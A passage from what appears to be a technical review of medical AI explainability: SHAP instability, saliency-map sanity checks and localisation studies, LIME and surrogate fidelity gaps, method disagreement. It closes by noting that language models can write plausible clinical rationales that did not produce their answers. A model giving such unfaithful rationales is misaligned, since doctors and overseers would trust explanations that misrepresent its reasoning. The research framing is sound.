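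When SHAP rankings change between training runs, each ranking may still correctly describe its own model, so the instability is not evidence that SHAP is unfaithful. The practical risk is that people will read too much into the change. If a vendor retrains its sepsis model and the top-ranked input changes from urea to creatinine, doctors may think the new version has learned something about sepsis, when only the random starting point of the training was different.

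### Fairness constraints and clinical data

Developers also change models on purpose, for example to make errors equally common in different racial groups. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, studied how this affects SHAP rankings. They used two datasets, one on urinary infections in feverish children under about two and one on serious bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants. On each, they trained four kinds of model with and without a constraint that Black and other patients should have similar rates of missed cases and false alarms.

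They compared the rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Model | Urinary infection (7 inputs) | Bleeding (210 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.91 |

With seven inputs, a correlation of 0.82 could mean that one input dropped two places and two other pairs of neighbours swapped. A doctor would notice this change, but most of the order would still be recognisable. The neural network's correlation of 0.61 suggests a larger change, but the constrained network found only about 1% of infections, so nobody would use it. The bleeding models were already nearly equal across groups, so the constraint had little to change.

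Anderson and Visweswaran describe several of the infection rankings as significantly different after the constraint, but their statistical test does not support that. It tests whether two rankings are related at all, and failing to prove a relationship does not prove a difference. With only seven inputs, even fairly similar rankings can fail the test.

Some of the changes also differed by group. For bleeding, the neural network's rankings had a correlation of 0.92 among Black patients and 0.76 among other patients. A hospital that checked only the overall correlation of 0.91 would have missed the larger change among the other patients.

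A fairness constraint makes the model use its inputs differently, so a faithful explanation should change too. A change in the explanations therefore does not show that the constraint damaged them. The study also did not retrain the models without the constraint for comparison, so some of the change may be the ordinary instability that Caraker and colleagues describe.

### Comparing the versions in use

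The versions of SHAP differ mainly in how they fill in unknown inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them. Some replace an unknown input with zero or the average, others draw it from real cases with or without regard to the known inputs, and others use cases with a different prediction. The researchers trained the same type of fast estimator for each version so that differences in the results would come from the definitions, not the software.

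No version did best on every measure. Versions that concentrated the credit on a few inputs gave explanations that were easier to tell apart when the predictions differed, but their values also changed more when the inputs changed slightly. A manufacturer would therefore have to choose between shorter explanations and more stable ones.

In the same study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but the explanations made the reviewers more confident. Standard computer measures of faithfulness and brevity did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. Most of the data concerned fraud and credit, with one dataset on maternal health, so the results are only indirect evidence about clinicians.

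## What saliency maps do and do not say about a medical image

At best, a saliency map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output. It does not show what the model recognised there, whereas a SHAP value for potassium at least refers to something a doctor can name. Some common saliency methods may not even highlight the parts that affected the output.

### Three ways to compute a map

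The simplest method is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. If S(x) is the model's score for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then the pixel's value on the map is

∂S/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every pixel.

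A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this matters with a model that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

If a model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0. A gradient-based saliency map therefore assigns x no importance, although x raised the output from 0 to 1. Something similar could happen on a chest X-ray. If a network's score for fluid around the lung is already at its maximum, making the area slightly whiter will not change the score, and the map may be blank where the fluid is.

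Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image x′, which is usually black. It moves from the baseline to the real image in a straight line and averages the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x a value of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough to estimate the average. The values always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. SHAP values similarly add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. The impossibility theorem in the previous section applies to both methods.

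The choice of baseline can hide important evidence. Air that escapes from a collapsed lung collects beside the chest wall and looks black on an X-ray. Suppose a model computes its score as max(0, b − a), where b is the brightness of the lung and a is the brightness of the strip next to the chest wall. In a healthy chest, the lung fills the strip, both values are 0.6, and the score is 0. In a patient with a collapsed lung, the strip is black, so a is 0 and the score is 0.6.

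The strip of air is as black as the baseline, so integrated gradients gives it a value of 0 and assigns the full 0.6 to the lung. The map therefore leaves out the only difference between this patient and a healthy one. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline with a score near zero, but that does not prevent the omission here, because the black image already has such a score. The plain gradient would have marked both the strip and the lung.

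Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented in *Grad-CAM*, does not score pixels directly. It uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of many channels. Each channel is a small grid of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the finding's score y with respect to every cell of every channel.
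2. Average the gradients within each channel k to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Aᵏ is the channel's grid and Z is the number of cells.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image and colour it.

The map is coarse because the grid has few cells. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the last layer has 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray that shows a 35 cm width of the body, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, and a nodule 1 cm in diameter would fill about an eighth of it. The smooth transitions between colours come from the stretching in step 4 and add no detail. Step 3 also removes any sign of evidence against the finding.

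The averaging in step 2 can even highlight the wrong place. Suppose a channel has two cells with values of 4 and 1, and the score depends only on the second cell. The gradients are 0 and 1, so the channel's weight is 0.5, and the map shows 2 for the first cell, which has no effect on the score, and 0.5 for the second. This cannot happen in networks that end by averaging each channel and adding up the weighted averages, because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a channel. DenseNet121, a common choice for chest X-rays, has this design.

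### Where, not what

Even when a saliency map highlights the right place, it does not identify the feature that mattered. Grad-CAM, for example, colours each cell according to a weighted sum of the model's channels. If one channel responds to the spiky edges of tumours, another responds to plastic tubes, and both have a weight of 0.5, then a cell with a value of 2 for edges and 0 for tubes gets a total of 1. A cell with 0 for edges and 2 for tubes gets the same total, and therefore the same colour, so a doctor cannot tell from the map which channel contributed. Listing the channels separately would rarely help, since few of them correspond to anything a doctor could name.

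Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest to drain the air, so a network trained to detect the condition can learn to recognise the tube instead. The tube is usually on the same side as the collapsed lung, so a saliency map that highlights that side does not show whether the network used the edge of the lung, the missing lung texture or the tube. A radiologist who can see the collapsed lung will probably assume that the network detected it too. If that assumption is wrong, the error would matter most for patients who do not have a tube yet, since they are the ones who need the diagnosis.

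The saliency map could suggest where to look, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on the tube. An analyst can test this by digitally removing the tube and running the model again. If the score drops from 90% to 20%, the model relied mainly on the tube, provided the editing left no other trace in the image.

Some features have no particular location in an image, so no region of a heat map can represent them. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) mentions X-rays taken with a portable machine. Staff use these machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so the look of the whole image can indicate a higher chance of pneumonia.

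Location alone can reveal a model's use of a shortcut outside the body, such as the patient information in Lago and colleagues' example. A later section examines how often maps expose such faults in practice, including in COVID-19 models. However, a coloured patch over the right lung is a poor explanation for a patient and would probably not meet the Court of Justice's standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

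### Testing maps on scrambled networks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This eventually erases everything the network learned, so a map that depended on that learning should end up looking completely different. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

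The tests covered a large network for everyday photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer, failed; its map of a bird hardly changed when all the network's weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that Guided Backprop produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

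Randomising the model's weights scrambled the signs of the pixel values in the integrated gradients map, but people could still make out the bird. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the shapes in the image survive even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

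They also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. An edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any clear tumour on an X-ray. A radiologist who saw the tumour outlined might conclude that the network had found it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images produced some of these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and an untrained one may both respond to it, so similar maps could both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only one of several objects. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop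 highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the sanity check. The plain gradient did equally well.

This criticism convincingly defends Guided Backprop against the charge that it ignores the model, but it does not show that the method is faithful on medical images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Passing it proves little, since a program that turned the network's weights into a random pattern of colours would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, which is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient.

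Arun and colleagues applied the weight test to chest X-rays and got quite different results from Adebayo and colleagues:

| Method | Photographs and digits (Adebayo and colleagues) | X-rays, collapsed lung (Arun and colleagues) | X-rays, pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
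| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Guided Backprop may have done better because X-rays contain many structures, which makes them more like the images that Yona and Greenfeld designed. But Arun and colleagues also used a different standard. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation resembled each other less than the maps of two randomly chosen patients did. This limit is stricter for a method whose maps differ greatly between patients, so the plain gradient's failure on collapsed lungs does not prove that its maps don't depend on the network. Only Grad-CAM passed in all three columns.

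### How well maps locate disease

Researchers and manufacturers often use heat maps to show where an abnormality is, although the network learned only to predict whether an image contains one. Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods for this purpose on two public X-ray collections, one of 10,675 images for collapsed lung and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. For each test image that contained the disease, they compared the hot pixels with an outline or box marking its location. They scored the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the hottest pixels are exactly those inside the outline or box.

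They added two comparisons. One was a network trained on outlines or boxes to locate the disease. The other was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| What marks the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (a smoothed version of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average outline for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
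| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, was the only method that significantly beat the average outline, a fixed picture that does not depend on the patient's X-ray. For pneumonia, the other seven methods did worse than this outline. Two of them, both smoothed by averaging over noisy copies of the image, did better with a random network than with the trained one.

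The maps also changed when Arun and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the same data. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two networks' maps for collapsed lungs scored 0.64 with XRAI and only 0.18 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. Two networks trained on outlines scored 0.98. As with SHAP rankings that change after retraining, each map could still be correct about its own network. But after a software update, a hospital may get a noticeably different map for the same X-ray with the same score.

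The fixed outline is a low standard, and radiologists set a higher one. In 2022, researchers compared saliency maps with radiologists on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford University. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on test images from 500 patients. Three others outlined the same findings independently, and the researchers measured both their outlines and the heat maps against those of the first two. They tested seven saliency methods and three network designs, and Grad-CAM with DenseNet121 generally did best.

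They used two measures, intersection over union (IoU) and hit rate. IoU is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical outlines and 1/3 for two equal squares that overlap by half. The hit rate is less strict. It is how often the hottest point of the map, or the single point that a radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower.

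The gap was widest for lung lesions such as nodules, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower. Maps did worse on small, long or irregular findings, as expected from a coarse grid. They also overlapped less with the outlines when the network was less confident. That relationship was weak, but it suggests that maps may be least accurate in the doubtful cases where a doctor would most want them.

Grad-CAM's IoU was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, one of which was consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. The borders of these findings are often unclear, and the two groups of radiologists had an IoU of only 0.72 even for an enlarged heart, the finding on which they agreed best. A low IoU can therefore reflect disagreement about the border as well as a poor map.

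### What overlap with an outline measures

On the same images, the network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.97. Yet the hottest point of the map fell on a device in only about 36% of cases. The network may have relied partly on other signs, such as the patient's position in bed, in which case the map may have been right. Or it may have relied on the devices, and Grad-CAM put the heat in the wrong place. Both could also be true. The overlap score is the same in each case, so it can't be used to tell whether the network relied on other signs or the map was wrong.

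High overlap is just as ambiguous, because a method that follows the visible structures in an image will tend to match a radiologist's outline regardless of what the network computes. In the study by Arun and colleagues, the average outline scored higher on pneumonia than seven methods that use the classifier, even though it does not use the classifier and so cannot be faithful to it. XRAI had the best overlap on both collections but failed the weight test on both, because its maps changed too little after the network had lost everything it had learned.

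*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction for breast MRI and notes that a map may overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or the way developers prepared it. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an object's surroundings may be a valid basis for a model's prediction. In one of their photographs, integrated gradients highlighted a butterfly and the leaf it was sitting on.

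Overlap between a saliency map and radiologists' outlines measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if researchers know from another source which part of the image the model used, as Yona and Greenfeld did because they had designed the task. Nobody knows this in advance for ordinary medical images. Overlap is still a fair test for a product that claims to locate disease, because the location is then part of the output. Arun and colleagues recommend that developers who want a location train a network to find it. A regulator can check the resulting box against radiologists' outlines, like any other prediction, without deciding whether it is an explanation.

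Recent studies still often cite overlap or doctors' approval as support for their explanations. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM reached an IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images, and its hottest point was in the right place 91% of the time. The few lesions the maps missed were typically very small or faint. Both figures are far better than the earlier ones for chest X-rays, but the tasks are hardly comparable because a CT slice shows a tumour without the ribs and heart in front of it.

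Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All the maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the rating does not cover maps for its mistakes. In 9% of the maps, the reviewers also saw signs that the network had responded to artefacts, which are marks or distortions that are not part of the patient's anatomy. Either the network sometimes relied on artefacts to reach a correct classification, or the maps misrepresented what it had relied on.

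Deleting the highest-ranked inputs, which in an image means covering the hot regions, is a more direct test of faithfulness. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the altered images can be unnatural, and that a score may fall only because they are unlike anything in the network's training data. A grey square on a lung might even resemble consolidation and raise the network's score for pneumonia. Filling the gap with realistic lung tissue would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide what the tissue would have looked like.

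### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention weights to determine how much each patch draws on the others. Developers can display these weights as a heat map without calculating gradients, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg noted for language models, attention weights may not reliably show which parts of the input mattered.

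Newer maps seem better at locating lesions. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* compared a transformer built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, with a convolutional network for three-dimensional scans. A radiologist who did not know which model had produced each map rated 50 maps from each of three datasets. The transformer's attention maps were more accurate than the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the correct slice of the scan in 37 of 150 cases and never pointed to the core of the lesion.

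That comparison changed both the network and the method of drawing the map, so the improvement could come from either. It also relied on one radiologist's judgement of location, which does not test faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examines the same kind of transformer on breast MRI, with a newer version of DINO. It describes earlier findings on medical transformers as inconsistent across tasks and designs, and notes that no comprehensive test of faithfulness existed for three-dimensional scans.

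Developers can also build a transformer so that its maps are easier to trust. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one designed to be readable patch by patch. When the researchers randomised its weights, its maps changed substantially, as they should. However, the images were not medical, and the objection to other models that pass this test also applies here.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text, have done worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) put medical models of this kind through three tests:

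- whether the heat map overlaps more with the radiologists' box than with boxes of other sizes or in other places;
- how well it matches radiologists' detailed outlines;
- whether the model's output depends on the hot patches, which the researchers checked by covering 256 patches of each image one at a time.

The control boxes in the first test address the problem that Arun and colleagues exposed with their average outline. A map that always highlights the middle of the chest will also overlap with many of the wrong boxes. Only the third test measures faithfulness. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

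The classifier result is the best evidence here in favour of saliency maps, because covering the highlighted patches affected the output. Saliency maps therefore need not be poor, though even these show only where the classifier responded. The vision-language models are newer, so better models do not automatically come with better explanations. A manufacturer that replaces a chest X-ray classifier with a vision-language model would have to test the heat maps again, even if the old ones were faithful and the new ones look the same.

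## Why surrogate models and written rationales can misdescribe the model

A surrogate model only has to imitate a black box's outputs, so an analyst can build one even when the black box's internals are secret. However, the surrogate may reach the same outputs in a different way. Similarly, a language model may write a sensible rationale for its medical answer that had no part in producing the answer.

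### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate. They illustrate it with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. It produces such a list in four steps:

1. Perturb the case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's data, each with some features switched off at random. In a clinical note it deletes words, and in an image it greys out patches.
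2. Query the model. The software runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
3. Weight by closeness. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. The software fits a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded outputs, and the weights are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²),

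where f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, and z′ records which features are still switched on in that copy. D is the distance between the copy and the original, σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K features. They select these with LASSO and then fit the weights by least squares.

The result can depend heavily on σ. Take the earlier model in which a drug is dangerous only for patients with poor kidney function, with a risk of 0.1 + 0.6AB. For a patient with both risk factors, the output is 0.7 if both stay switched on and 0.1 otherwise. If D² is the number of features switched off and every combination appears equally often, LIME gives the drug these weights:

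| Neighbourhood | Weight of the drug |
|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.30 |
| σ = 1 | 0.44 |
| Very narrow | 0.60 |

Each figure is correct for its neighbourhood. The drug's SHAP value for the same patient was 0.225. Only the surrogate fitted to the narrowest neighbourhood gives how much the prediction would fall if the patient stopped the drug. But that surrogate is useless further away, where it gives a patient with neither risk factor a risk of −50%. A doctor who sees a single number will not usually know which neighbourhood width the software used.

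Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. First, switching off patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour is everywhere in the image. The same problem would arise if a model relied on the general look of X-rays from a portable machine. Second, if the model's output changes in a complicated way even among inputs similar to the patient's, there may be no weighted sum that describes it well. They suggest measuring how closely the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies and showing users the result.

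### Different explanations from repeated runs

LIME alters the copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust" to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. According to *Green LIME* (2025), instability is the most frequent criticism of the method, and an input can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in another. Narrowing the neighbourhood tends to make the instability worse, because fewer copies carry enough weight to affect the result.

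*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study that ran LIME 20 times for each patient to get consistent explanations. Averaging 20 independent runs cuts the random error to about a fifth, but it doesn't correct errors from a badly chosen neighbourhood or from fitting a weighted sum to a model that doesn't behave like one. Developers can also get the same result every time by using the same random numbers in each run, but this only hides the uncertainty.

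Classifiers of clinical notes are particularly difficult to explain. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP often highlight trivial words. Both methods usually score single words, although many medical terms, such as "chronic kidney disease", consist of several. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the many modified versions of LIME, treats locality, fidelity and stability as separate problems. A version that gives the same explanation every time may therefore still imitate the model badly.

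### What a fidelity of 97% can hide

To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the black box on data from many patients, then trains a small decision tree to predict the black box's outputs rather than the patients' true diagnoses. The analyst then measures fidelity as the share of other patients on whom the tree and the black box agree.

Suppose a neural network predicts which pneumonia patients are at high risk of dying. Like the models in the pneumonia project, it has learned to associate asthma with lower risk. It classifies patients over 75 as high-risk unless they have asthma, and everyone else as low-risk. The analyst's tree splits only on whether the patient is over 75. The test group of 1,000 includes 30 patients over 75 who have asthma.

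| Patients | Number | Tree and network agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly with asthma | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 970 | 970 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The tree leaves out the one rule that could lead to a patient's death. Doctors who had read the tree would expect the network to flag an 80-year-old with asthma, and might be reassured when it didn't. A reviewer who compared the tree and the network on 50 randomly chosen patients would have about a one in five chance of seeing no disagreement.

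A hospital could run both models on every new patient and withhold the tree's explanation whenever the outputs differ. The 30 patients on whom the models disagree would then get no explanation instead of a false one. A surrogate can also achieve high overall fidelity easily if the original model rarely raises an alert. If the original model flags only 30 patients in 1,000, a surrogate that classifies everyone as low-risk will also have 97% fidelity.

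### Fidelity gaps between groups of patients

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps in real data in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022). They used LIME, SHAP, small decision trees and additive models to imitate a logistic regression and a neural network. Their four datasets covered income, law students, criminal defendants and 21,139 intensive care cases.

The largest gap was among the law students, where LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 21 percentage points below average for the worst-served racial group. In the intensive-care data, fidelity differed between the sexes by only one or two points for LIME, the trees and the additive models. The gaps were larger when Balagopalan and colleagues used the AUC, which here measures how well the surrogate's scores separate the patients whom the black box flags from the rest. The gap then reached 8.1 points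 for a tree that imitated the logistic regression. The AUC is more informative when a black box flags few patients, because a surrogate cannot score well on it by classifying everyone as low-risk.

SHAP showed no gaps when it used all the inputs, because its values are defined to add up to the prediction. Despite this perfect fidelity, a doctor can misread the individual values in all the ways described earlier. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer inputs, as developers often do to make them readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

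Training the trees on equal numbers of people from each group did not reliably help, and in one comparison on the intensive-care data it widened the gap considerably. The group with the poorest explanations was not always the smallest, so developers cannot tell from group size which patients will be worst affected.

These gaps can also mislead an auditor. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that when an auditor uses a surrogate to compare how often a model flags two groups, the measured difference is off by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors in those groups. If a model flags 20% of men and 20% of women, but its surrogate flags 20% of men and 12% of women, the auditor will find a bias of eight percentage points that the model does not have. Counting the model's own alerts would avoid the error.

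### Whether a faithful surrogate would replace the model

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation used alongside the original "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and a doctor who cannot tell which patients those are cannot rely on it.

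This is a strong argument against global surrogates. A small tree that matched a neural network on every possible patient would be an interpretable model with the same accuracy, and a hospital would have no medical reason to keep the network.

The argument is weaker against local explanations, which can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "With a lactate of 2, this patient would not have triggered an alert" can be entirely true of a sepsis model, even though nobody could use that sentence to score the next patient.

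In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is simple. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that the slope of the model's output at one patient is not informative if we know only that the model's output changes smoothly. SHAP values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative for suitably simple models, such as shallow trees.

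Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 2 percentage points per unit of lactate at the patient's current level. If the slope can change without limit, its current value puts no bound on the predicted risk when lactate is one unit lower. If the slope can change by at most 1 point for each unit of lactate, the predicted risk at that lower level must be between 1.5 and 2.5 points lower. A manufacturer's explanations would be much more useful if it could prove such a limit.

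Günther and colleagues' theorems concern what an explanation guarantees, so explanations of ordinary medical models may often be a better guide than the theorems suggest. The sentence about lactate is also still true of the one alternative it describes, and a patient contesting a decision may need nothing more.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends approximate explanations by comparing them with idealised scientific models, which help people understand the world although they are literally false. It cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changed inputs. To reduce the risk of misleading users, it suggests combining several explanations and adding information about the system's design, training data and reliability.

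The comparison with science holds only if users know where the approximation fails. A physicist who ignores air resistance for a falling stone knows not to do so for a feather. Doctors who use the pneumonia tree don't know whether it fails for elderly patients with asthma unless someone has measured its fidelity for that group.

Hatherley and colleagues concede a related point with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about their own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the decision. An unfaithful medical explanation has the same defect, because changing the input it cites may leave the model's output unchanged.

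### The same answers for different reasons

A surrogate can match the model's output on every real patient tested and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a black box uses only creatinine and its surrogate uses only urea, and both values are high or both are normal in all 1,000 test patients. Fidelity is 100%, but the two models will give different predictions for a patient whose internal bleeding has raised urea alone.

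An analyst could have found the difference by running both models on artificial patients with only one value raised. If two models agree on every possible input, they give the same answer to every question about what would have changed the result, and any remaining difference in their calculations hardly matters to a doctor. Problems arise when the models differ on combinations of values that nobody tests. LIME tests altered cases, but some describe patients who could not exist, and fitting those well may make the surrogate less accurate for realistic patients.

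Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret criminal-justice model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This surrogate could not show whether COMPAS used race, because models with and without race can give nearly the same scores. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

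Companies can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that this risk applies to every post-hoc method that treats the model as a black box.

### When explanation methods disagree

Many analysts run several explanation methods on the same prediction, hoping they will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, the data scientists mostly meant that the methods gave different top inputs, ordered the top inputs differently, or differed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

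Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For the articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. For the photographs, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches, while the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. On the defendant and borrower data, disagreement was either similar for neural networks and logistic regression or stronger for neural networks.

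Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

None of those datasets was medical, and results on medical data vary widely. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME ranked the same three inputs highest: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found a rank correlation of at most 0.11 between SHAP, LIME and a third method, which measures how much accuracy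 a model loses when an input is scrambled. On chest X-rays, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) found consistently low agreement between LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM.

LIME and SHAP gave different figures in the drug example because they measure different things, so disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is faulty. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a theoretical result that no single attribution method can approximate every model faithfully. But a doctor who sees only one method's list won't know that another method would have produced a different one.

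Agreement between explanation methods also proves little, because two methods that both work by altering inputs can produce the same error. The heart failure study nevertheless calls the three inputs that both its methods identified "indisputably the core predictors".

It is more informative to test a method on a model whose workings are already known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME's overall ranking of inputs with the exact ranking from a readable additive model that identified people who had had a heart attack. About six of LIME's top ten inputs belonged there, and it put roughly four out of five pairs of inputs in the right order. These results are far better than chance, but the other four or so inputs in the top ten would have misled a reader. A black box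 with more complicated interactions would probably be harder to imitate.

### Rationales that language models write

A language model can write a step-by-step argument for a diagnosis, which researchers call a chain of thought. This looks much more like a consultant's answer than a list of weights does. But *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models. Evaluators can use a checklist to confirm that a rationale contains the right medical facts, but not that those facts led to the answer.

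Researchers usually test whether a rationale is faithful by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. They either delete something the rationale relied on, or add a misleading hint and check whether the rationale mentions it.

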